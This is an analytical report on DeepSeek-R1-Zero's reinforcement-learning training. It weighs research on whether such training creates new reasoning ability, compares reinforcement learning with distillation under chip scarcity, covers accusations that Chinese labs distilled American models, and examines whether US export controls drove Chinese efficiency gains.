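| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
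| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |

DeepSeek blames the drop from R1-Zero to Dev1 on the small number of examples. That is plausible, since Dev1 had only copied a few thousand answers while R1-Zero had learned from millions of attempts. The two models differ in too many ways for the drop to prove that human ways of reasoning hold a model back.

The finished R1 is a better test, and it still scored nine points below R1-Zero on the CNMO and four points below on GPQA. DeepSeek doesn't explain these gaps. The edited examples and the language reward may have lowered R1's scores, and DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what people would think of. But R1's training also used less than half as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's and covered many more kinds of task. Separating these causes would require training two models that differ only in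 the edited examples, and DeepSeek reports no such experiment.

### Whether the base model could already reason

DeepSeek presents R1-Zero's habit of checking itself as a result of reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tested this by running V3-Base on 500 MATH questions, using R1-Zero's template. The base model already wrote phrases like "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem", as did nearly all the other base models they examined. R1-Zero used such phrases more often, but its answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication in which a model learned to correct itself without using the chatty "aha" tone, so the phrases are a poor measure of self-correction.

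This undermines the claim that self-checking emerged suddenly during training, but it doesn't cast doubt on the rise in scores. Reinforcement learning can make an occasional habit regular. The accuracy comparison is also hard to interpret, because a model may check itself most on the questions it finds hardest, which it would get wrong more often anyway.

Liu and colleagues also found, in DeepSeek's favour, that V3-Base was the least likely of the models they tested to answer questions without a template, and they call it "a nearly pure base model". Many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero started instead from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, which answered every question even without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had included question-and-answer pairs in the pre-training text, which would make these models partly fine-tuned already.

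Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) posed a more serious challenge in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave base models and versions of them trained by reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more than its trained version after 128 attempts.

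For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2 percent of its attempts. Training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90 percent and lowers it on the second to zero. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 2 to 45 percent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. They found that a model trained by distillation from R1 gained a wider range.

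With 256 attempts, lucky guesses might have inflated the base models' scores. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. However, the models they tested had 7 to 32 billion parameters and did not include R1-Zero.

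Later work has mostly confirmed that the gains are largely in reliability. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the versions they had started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or being right more often on problems the earlier version sometimes solved. Problems that the earlier version had failed in all eight attempts accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points of the improvement. All 20 models had started from versions that already reasoned at length, so the results are weaker evidence about R1-Zero, which started from a plain base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that a base model solves only occasionally, where training can settle on a wrong approach and drop the rare right one.

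Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, followed R1-Zero's method more closely, using GRPO and no fine-tuning on a model with 4 billion parameters. Training raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the untrained model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models differed, at about 4 percent of positions. This recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35 percent of the gain.

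These results suggest that the base model could carry out most of the reasoning but went wrong at a few decisive steps. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampling method that favours answers to which the base model already assigns a high probability, but it brought no gain on the AIME. The training had therefore done more than make the base model's likely answers even more likely.

Other researchers maintain that reinforcement learning can create new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the training improves small steps a model can already do, and that these combine into long solutions the base model never produced. Arithmetic makes this plausible. A model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90 percent, it will solve the problem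 about once in eight attempts. Whether to call that a new ability or a sharper old one is partly a question of definition, since the base model could have produced the solution in principle, but only after an impractical number of attempts.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do. This would address the weakness in GRPO that a model learns nothing from a question it never solves. Yang also cites a report that much longer training widens the set of problems a model can solve. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved. It suggests that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities.

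The rise from 15.6 to 77.9 percent is a real gain for a user who asks a question once, whichever side is right. The dispute matters more for a lab that is short of chips. If reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities that the model gained in pre-training, such a lab cannot use it to make up for a weak base model. DeepSeek's failures with smaller models suggest the same limit.

### OpenAI's text in the training data

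DeepSeek says that it pre-trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text written by other models. But it acknowledges that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. So if V3-Base could already reason to some extent, R1-Zero may have been building on solutions written by OpenAI's models, even though its last stage of training used no human-written solutions.

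DeepSeek replied with an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out a month later, so Qwen2-Math-7B's training text could not have contained o1's answers. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, the model scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release, the scores were 18.1 and 4.6 percent.

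The experiment shows that a model can improve in this way without having been trained on text from a reasoning model. It does not rule out that answers from OpenAI's earlier models, which were common on the web by August 2024, contributed to the improvement. It also cannot show how much of R1-Zero's much higher score depended on the text V3-Base was trained on.

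## Whether scarce compute favours reinforcement learning or imitation

Whether a shortage of chips pushes labs toward reinforcement learning depends on what else they could do with their chips. Reinforcement learning takes less compute than pre-training a larger model, but more than training a model to copy a better one's answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero became a strong reasoner with no worked solutions to copy, but that alone does not show that scarcity has this effect.

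### Reinforcement learning in place of more pre-training

R1-Zero improved greatly in mathematics with only about 4 percent as many GPU-hours as it took to pre-train its base model, V3. If DeepSeek had spent those GPU-hours on pre-training instead, it could have added about 560 billion tokens to V3's 14.8 trillion, which would probably have changed the model very little.

The method also saves the labour of writing worked solutions, which helps any lab that pays annotators, whether or not it has enough chips.

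Export controls also interfere less with reinforcement learning than with pre-training. R1-Zero's run used 512 H800s, fewer than the roughly 750 H100s that a data centre abroad can still rent to Chinese companies without a licence. A lab that has lost its larger rented clusters could therefore still repeat that run if it already had the base model.

A lab that has done little reinforcement learning can also do much more of it without adding much to its total training compute. If reinforcement learning uses a share r of the compute used for pre-training, then doing ten times as much multiplies the total by (1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r). For R1-Zero, with r at about 0.04, the total would rise by only about a third. Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that American labs got their early gains this way, with almost no increase in total compute. He calculates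 that once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

### OpenAI's o1 and the spending of richer labs

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, four months before R1. It had plenty of chips and still found reinforcement learning worthwhile. It published a chart on which o1's AIME score rose steadily with the compute spent on reinforcement learning, so every other lab could see that the approach worked. But OpenAI did not publish its training method, and it hid the model's full chain of thought from users. DeepSeek therefore knew roughly what reinforcement learning could achieve, but it could not simply copy o1's reasoning.

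The few available figures suggest that labs with fewer chips devote a smaller share of their compute to reinforcement learning than labs with more. If scarcity favoured reinforcement learning, their share should be larger.

| Model | Date | Compute for reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | September 2024 | About 1%, a rough guess by Ord |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2%, including fine-tuning |
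| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 4% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 100%, from a chart by xAI |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | More than 10%, including other post-training |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs. At the pace of DeepSeek's H800s, that many chips would finish R1-Zero's whole run in about half an hour. Ord did not think that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had reached xAI's proportion by November 2025, but he expected that they were not far off.

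These figures are crude. xAI's comes from a bar chart in a launch video, and DeepSeek's for V3.2 covers everything after pre-training, some of which is imitation. DeepSeek's share rose about fiftyfold in a year, so Chinese labs are moving toward reinforcement learning too. But the lab in the table with the largest share had far more chips than DeepSeek.

### How much a model learns from its training

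In reinforcement learning, a model has to write a whole answer before it gets feedback on whether the answer was right. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord compares how much information a model gets from this feedback and from pre-training. He measures information in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In pre-training, each token provides at most 16 bits at the start and about 3 bits once the model has learned the common patterns. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, the model gets at most one bit from an answer that may run to 10,000 tokens.

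It gets the full bit only if it was as likely to succeed as to fail. If its chance of success is p, the reward carries this many bits on average:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit for a problem that the model solves half the time and 0.08 bits for one that it solves once in a hundred attempts.

At 3 bits per token, DeepSeek's figures imply that V3's pre-training supplied about 44 trillion bits, or 17 million per GPU-hour. Grading R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers as right or wrong supplied at most one bit per answer, or roughly 50 bits per GPU-hour.

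Five million bits is less than a megabyte, yet R1-Zero's AIME score rose by 62 points, so some bits are evidently far more useful than others. Ord accepts this, and points out that success or failure always matters to the task, whereas the exact wording of a hasty web comment hardly matters. The result also fits the evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model use abilities it already has, since choosing among existing behaviours takes much less information than learning new facts.

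Ord suspects that the main drawback of reinforcement learning is that it improves a narrower range of abilities. Pre-training on the whole web gave models many abilities that their developers had not planned, while reinforcement learning improves the skills that developers choose to train. A lab that relies on it to catch up may do so in mathematics and programming but stay behind elsewhere.

The problem gets worse for models that work on long tasks by themselves. Ord estimates that an attempt at such a task can take a million tokens, and it may produce only one right-or-wrong signal. Developers can give partial credit, but he doubts a model could get more than a few useful bits from it.

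In distillation, a model learns from every token of the answers it copies, as it does in pre-training. Distillation therefore makes much better use of scarce chips than reinforcement learning does, as long as a better model exists to write the answers.

### Diminishing returns

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that results follow an S-shaped curve as compute increases:

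R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after training with compute C. It starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling A. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20 percent, has a ceiling of 80 percent, and B is 1. At C_mid it solves 50 percent. Doubling the compute raises this to 60 percent, a second doubling to 68 percent, and a third to 73 percent.

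The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that this research took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, four times as many as R1-Zero's run. It also reports that a large mixture-of-experts model overtook a dense 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore favours labs that could already afford a large base model.

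*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that most training runs at labs with limited compute end far short of the point where scores level off, and that before that point each doubling of compute adds about the same amount to the score. Ord finds a similar pattern in OpenAI's chart for o1, where a hundredfold increase in compute raised the AIME score from about 33 to 66 percent, or about 5 percentage points per doubling. A lab with few chips still benefits from reinforcement learning, but it can double its compute fewer times.

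Reasoning models also take more compute to run. Ord attributes most of the early gains to longer answers, which in one example used about 30 times as many tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. Either way, a model trained to imitate long answers will usually write long answers too, so running costs give a lab little reason to prefer either method.

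### DeepSeek's own comparison

DeepSeek tried both methods on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. It trained one version with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science questions for more than 10,000 steps. It trained the other, without reinforcement learning, to imitate the 800,000 examples it had put together for R1.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Copying |
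|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Reinforcement learning brought the model level with QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size from Alibaba. But copying a stronger model (distillation) gave better results on every test. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that smaller models trained by reinforcement learning "require enormous computational power and may not even achieve the performance of distillation". It adds that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

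DeepSeek doesn't give the GPU-hours for either version, but its settings allow an estimate. The examples average about 5,400 tokens and total about 4.3 billion, and the model trained on them two or three times. That took around 2 × 10²¹ operations by the rule of thumb for training compute. At the pace of V3's training, this would take between 1,400 and 2,100 GPU-hours and cost about 4,000 dollars at most.

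The reinforcement-learning version wrote more than 5 million answers. Even if these answers were only as long as the copied examples, writing them and learning from them took three to four times as many operations as imitation did. The difference in GPU-hours was probably much larger, because chips run well below their full calculating speed when generating text. R1-Zero, which has a similar number of active parameters, wrote about as many answers and took 101,000 GPU-hours to train.

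This estimate leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours on top of V3's pre-training, and DeepSeek could distil its reasoning only because it had done reinforcement learning first. A lab that imitates another company's model doesn't need that compute, but it pays for the model's answers.

### The dispute over distillation

Labs in many countries distil models, and the practice is not in itself illegal. The dispute is over Chinese labs that train on the outputs of American models in breach of the owners' terms of use.

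Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents in November 2026 and linked distillation directly to the shortage of chips, as reported in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers with limited compute because an American model answers a difficult question once and the Chinese team can use the answer repeatedly to train its own model. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

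American companies began making detailed accusations against Chinese labs early in 2026. Liu (2026) reported in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that OpenAI had sent a memo to a congressional committee accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. Later in February, Anthropic said three Chinese labs had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its findings, which it based on account data and reports from other companies.

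The dispute intensified in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's strongest model on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Kratsios relied on information held by the US government. He also said that Moonshot had bought restricted Nvidia servers and used others in Thailand. Unemployment Labs found traces of Blackwell chips in K3, which support his claim about hardware but do not show whether Moonshot distilled Anthropic's model.

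In September Anthropic said that Moonshot had passed questions from Kimi's users to Claude and presented the answers as its own, nearly 300,000 of them in one case, and had then trained Kimi on such answers. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reports that Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Xiaomi of distillation. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September. Lin adds that OpenAI linked only part of the activity it had disrupted to people associated with Moonshot.

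Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. China's commerce ministry said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no factual or legal basis. Chinese officials were more conciliatory in talks with the US Commerce Department in July. An American official quoted by Reuters said they defended distillation as a standard technique but were open to acting against intellectual property theft.

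Outsiders cannot check the American companies' main evidence, because it consists of the companies' own records of who used their models. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the claims about K3 and that some pointed to its technical innovations. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ran the most useful independent test. He analysed K3's answers statistically and found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them.

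Greenblatt's result suggests that K3 learned from text written by Claude, but it does not establish how Moonshot got that text. Moonshot may have collected it by accident from web pages, which contain plenty of it, just as V3's pre-training text contained answers from OpenAI's models. An accident seems less likely the more often a model makes this mistake, but only Moonshot knows what it trained on.

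The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a lab gained. DeepSeek's distilled models were trained on 800,000 examples, so the millions of exchanges attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot could have changed their models considerably. The 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek might have improved particular skills, but they cannot explain V3's efficiency, which came from its design and software.

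Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic has long supported export controls. It argued in February that the campaigns strengthened the case for controls, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. DeepSeek's experiment suggests that distillation takes few chips, at least for a model with 32 billion parameters. But a lab still needs many chips to pre-train a base model worth improving, so the controls still constrain labs that distil.

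### What labs do when they lose a teacher

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about unauthorised distillation in April 2026, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October. The new limits on rented chips followed in November. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combination a short-term "total lockdown".

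Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that the measures against distillation would probably affect some Chinese labs before the limits on rented chips do, because the measures disrupt the post-training behind interim releases, while the chip limits mainly affect pre-training. Reinforcement learning on a base model the lab already owns looks like the natural replacement for both.

Many labs seem to have first looked for another model to distil. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports, citing people with direct knowledge, that many Chinese companies turned to Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down on distillation. If Google does the same, this option may disappear too.

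Chinese labs can also train their models to imitate each other's open-weight models, which American companies can't withdraw. DeepSeek trained a large model, R1, by reinforcement learning and then trained smaller models on its reasoning. If American models become unavailable, a few large Chinese labs may therefore have to do more reinforcement learning while the rest imitate their models.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from November 2026, estimates that Chinese models could fall nine months behind American ones, up from three to six months in September. A gap that wide would mean neither new teachers nor reinforcement learning had made up for the losses. However, the estimate combines the effects of lost distillation and lost chips. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Lin describes a lab that has replaced distillation with reinforcement learning, so for now the shift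 is only a reasonable prediction.

### When scarcity favours each method

A shortage of chips favours reinforcement learning when a lab has a large base model, questions whose answers a program can check, and no better model to copy. DeepSeek was in this position in late 2024. Soon afterwards, other labs could download DeepSeek's R1 and train their own models on its outputs, so the same shortage gave them a reason to imitate.

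A lab that cannot reliably check answers has to rely on examples or learned reward models, which limited how much reinforcement learning DeepSeek could do on tasks such as writing. DeepSeek also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because testing each attempt took so long. It expected R1's successors to improve there by copying selected solutions or by running the tests alongside other work.

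Small models benefit most from imitation. Pure reinforcement learning failed on DeepSeek's smaller models, but a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent on the AIME, compared with 9.3 percent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A lab whose model is already among the best has nobody left to copy, so if Chinese labs catch up with American ones, they will need reinforcement learning to go further, however many chips they have.

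## Whether the controls caused the efficiency gains

Chinese labs learned to get more out of each chip while the export controls were in force. American labs did too, though they could buy as many chips as they could pay for. If the controls caused the Chinese gains, the chip shortage must have changed what engineers worked on or how well they did it. Economists have studied whether scarcity of other inputs, mostly labour, has similar effects for almost a century.

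### When scarcity encourages invention

The British economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economic historians have used the idea to explain why 19th-century American factories, which were short of workers, adopted machines sooner than British ones. It may also explain why the spinning jenny spread quickly in Britain, where wages were high, and slowly in France and India. Villasenor's claim that "scarcity fosters innovation" applies the same reasoning to chips.

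Daron Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, shows that the reasoning holds only under a certain condition. A shortage of workers makes labour-saving machines more attractive, but it also leaves fewer people to work with any new technology and lowers the profits that would pay for it. The outcome depends on how better technology changes the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more worker. If Y is output, L is labour and θ is the level of technology:

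- when ∂²Y/∂L∂θ is negative, better technology makes an extra worker less valuable, and scarcity encourages progress
- when ∂²Y/∂L∂θ is positive, better technology makes an extra worker more valuable, and scarcity discourages progress

For an AI lab, L is compute and θ is the efficiency of its methods. A method that doubles what a lab gets from each chip also doubles what it would get from one more, which suggests that scarcity discourages research on efficiency. *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) makes a similar point with cars. If Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times as far on the same petrol, large oil reserves would have become more valuable. The think tank uses this to argue for keeping chips from China. By Acemoglu's condition, the same reasoning also implies that a lab with few chips gains less from efficient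 methods than a lab with many.

Diminishing returns work in the opposite direction. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, gave the example of a model that solves 20 percent of a set of coding tasks after 1 million dollars of training, 40 percent after 10 million and 60 percent after 100 million. Each tenfold increase adds 20 points, so a method that doubles efficiency adds about 6 points at any level of spending. If capability is a function V of efficiency A times compute C, the quantity in Acemoglu's condition is:

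∂²V/∂A∂C = V′(AC) + AC × V″(AC)

If the curve is logarithmic, as in Amodei's example, the two terms cancel, and scarcity neither encourages nor discourages research on efficiency. Scarcity would encourage it only if returns fell off faster than they do on a logarithmic curve.

Scarcity has a clearer effect on the direction of research. A lab with money can improve its models by buying chips or by paying engineers to use chips better. The controls close off much of the first option, so the lab should put more of its effort into the second, even if it makes less progress overall.

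Acemoglu complicates the claim that the controls backfired. In a competitive economy where each firm already uses the technology that suits it best, a small shortage cannot produce a net advance. A firm that changes its methods because workers have become scarce is switching to one it could have used before but had rejected as worse. A shortage of chips could therefore leave Chinese AI better off only if labs had been overlooking good methods, or if the benefits went to others who had not paid for the research. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so other labs do benefit, but they include its American competitors.

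### What would have happened without the controls

If the export controls caused V3's efficiency, then without them DeepSeek would have bought more or better chips and trained its models less efficiently. It probably would have bought more chips. It is harder to know whether it would have used them less efficiently, because labs with plenty of chips don't usually waste them. Amodei says that such labs put the savings from each new method into training better models. With more chips, DeepSeek might have used V3's design to train a larger model.

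The controls backfired only if the efficiency gains they caused were worth more to China than the chips it lost. A lab that loses three-quarters of its compute has to become four times as efficient to make up for the loss, on top of any improvement it would have made anyway.

DeepSeek's history can't show whether the controls caused its efficiency gains. The company began in 2023, after the first chip rules, so it has made all its models under the controls and has no earlier ones to compare them with.

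### Evidence that scarcity redirected research

Liang Wenfeng said in a 2024 interview that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The Foundation for American Innovation quotes him to argue that the controls work. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research institute RAND, also cites his complaint about the chip embargo. His words are good evidence that DeepSeek wanted chips it could not get, but not that the shortage made it more efficient.

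V3's design is more specific evidence. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because the H800's links were slow, and a lab with H100s could have chosen differently. Most of V3's other techniques would have saved money on any chip. Even so, the Foundation for American Innovation, which wants tighter controls, concedes that the existing controls forced DeepSeek's engineers to look for tricks to make the most of their hardware.

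Jin and colleagues' finding that Chinese research turned toward saving compute is weaker than it first appears. They counted preprints on topics such as compression and faster inference, subtracted the American count from the Chinese one for each quarter, and compared the result with the third quarter of 2022, just before the controls. If each country started with 100 such papers a quarter, and China later had 300 and the United States 200, the measure would rise by 100. That could happen even if Chinese AI research had tripled in every field, with the same share devoted to efficiency. The data also start in 2022, too late to show whether the rise was already under way.

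Older restrictions allow better-designed tests. In 2007 the US government restricted sales to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses, after a review led it to drop 18 of the 77 categories it had planned to cover. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only goods in the dropped categories. Relative to the second group, the first group's imports of controlled goods from all countries fell by 55 percent, its spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49 percent, and its patent applications rose by 41 percent. The response came mainly from firms that the state did not own, which makes it more relevant to a company like DeepSeek.

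World Bank economists found the opposite when they studied US restrictions on particular companies instead of particular goods. The US Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared 182 listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones and found that the listed firms then produced fewer and less important patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors.

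The two results can both be right, because a firm that loses a part can try to invent a replacement, but losing research partners also removes a source of ideas. The chip rules are closer to the 2007 rule, since they restrict a product and leave DeepSeek free to read American papers. But neither study measures efficiency. A firm that has to reinvent a part it used to import may file many patents and end up with something no better than the original. Chen, in *US sanctions boost China’s R&D investment and output in some hi-tech fields*, reports signs of this problem in a Chinese study of nearly 1,000 companies between 2010 and 2020. The study found that American sanctions had raised R&D investment by 52.9 percent, but also that innovation had become much more expensive.

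CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, covers thirty companies from the United States or allied countries that make chips or chipmaking tools. None of them is a Chinese AI lab, but the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) cites the study in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, in a passage on how Chinese firms adapted, as a sign that controls "strengthened rather than weakened competitive capabilities".

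Schumacher examined whether these companies innovated less once they could sell less to China. He used their calls with investors to identify which ones the controls had affected, and compared R&D spending in the two years before and after each set of rules. After October 2022, spending rose by 68 percent at the affected companies and by 27 percent at the others. He suggests the difference may be because the affected companies supplied AI data centres, a booming market. He also writes in the study's introduction that their patents rose more, but explains later that it was too early to count patents for that period. These companies lost customers, whereas DeepSeek lost a supplier, so their spending is not evidence of how a lab responds to a shortage of chips.

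None of these studies directly tests whether the controls caused the efficiency gains. A direct test would compare the compute used by Chinese and American labs that reached the same capability at the same time. It would also cover the years before the controls, in case the Chinese labs already used less compute.

### Costs were already falling

The main argument against crediting the controls is that AI was getting cheaper everywhere, including where chips were plentiful. RAND says that better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months for twelve years, which amounts to 18 halvings, or a 262,000-fold reduction. Chip performance at a given price also doubles about every two years. Together, the two trends cut costs about fourfold a year, which matches Amodei's guess.

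| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's team, 2020 | Algorithms | 1.7-fold |
| RAND | Algorithms | 2.8-fold |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Algorithms | 1.8- to 5.3-fold |
| Abiri | Cost of matching GPT-3, 2020 to 2022 | 3.2-fold |
| RAND, including hardware | Algorithms and chips | 4-fold |
| Amodei, 2025 | Algorithms, engineering and chips | About 4-fold |

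The estimates are not all independent. RAND's eight months and the Foundation's range of 5 to 14 months match the central estimate and margin of error in a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. But the estimates all show that costs were falling quickly before the United States restricted any AI chips. RAND also reports that the cost of training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy fell from more than 1,000 dollars in 2017 to 5 dollars in 2021.

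American labs were also lowering their prices. Amodei says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released 15 months after GPT-4, beat GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price.

The compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls over time, which makes any lab that arrives later look efficient. If it falls fourfold a year, a lab that matches a model nine months after its release needs only about a third of the compute its developers used, even if the lab is no better than others at saving compute.

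Amodei uses this reasoning to argue that V3 was "on-trend at best". Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Anthropic trained it 9 to 12 months before he wrote. He therefore expects that an equally good model would cost a third or a quarter as much by the time of V3. He judges V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two in compute, so on this trend it should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.

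If Sonnet cost 30 million dollars, V3's 5.6 million was a little under a fifth of that, so V3 was slightly behind Amodei's trend. But this result depends on his assumptions. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, it was ahead of the trend. He does not give Sonnet's exact cost, and he was judging a competitor's model.

The choice of comparison matters even more. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, five months before V3, and used eleven times as many GPU-hours to train it. A fourfold annual efficiency trend would explain only about a 1.8-fold difference over those five months. V3's efficiency therefore looks well ahead of the trend when compared with Meta's model but ordinary when compared with Anthropic's, largely because Meta's was a dense model.

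Even if V3 was exactly on trend, DeepSeek might have fallen behind the trend without the pressure of the controls. But labs with plenty of chips were cutting costs at a similar rate, so a shortage was not necessary for gains like these. Villasenor's claim that Chinese engineers were innovating in ways their American counterparts were not fits only part of V3, because several of its techniques began at American companies.

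### Fewer chips and fewer experiments

AI researchers discover efficient methods by running experiments, most of which fail, and experiments need chips. RAND argues that a chip shortage therefore limits the discovery of new methods even as it makes them more desirable. DeepSeek could run such experiments on the A100s it acquired before the controls, and RAND suggests that this early abundance of chips may have contributed to DeepSeek's efficiency.

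RAND also argues that if less compute produced better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. This is a fair reply to the claim that scarcity is good for AI research in general, but it does not refute the narrower claim that scarcity leads researchers to focus on saving compute. A start-up could be very good at saving compute and still have a worse model.

The Foundation for American Innovation comes close to accepting the narrower claim. It says plentiful hardware lets American researchers work on different kinds of problems, and gives OpenAI's reasoning models as an example. In its account, American labs used their chips to find a new way to improve models, which DeepSeek then copied.

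Amodei denies that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, because he thinks the company was not far behind its American competitors in chips. He takes the reported figure of 50,000 chips and guesses that this was a half to a third of what a major American lab had. But the reported mixture of chips has only about half the computing power of 50,000 H100s. If the American labs had mostly H100s, they had four to six times as much computing power as DeepSeek. A gap that large would have seriously constrained DeepSeek, even if many of its techniques had nothing to do with the shortage.

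Most people who write about what caused the efficiency gains have an interest in the answer. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and campaigns for export controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposes them. Brookings, which published Villasenor's article, discloses donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, but says that donors do not influence its authors.

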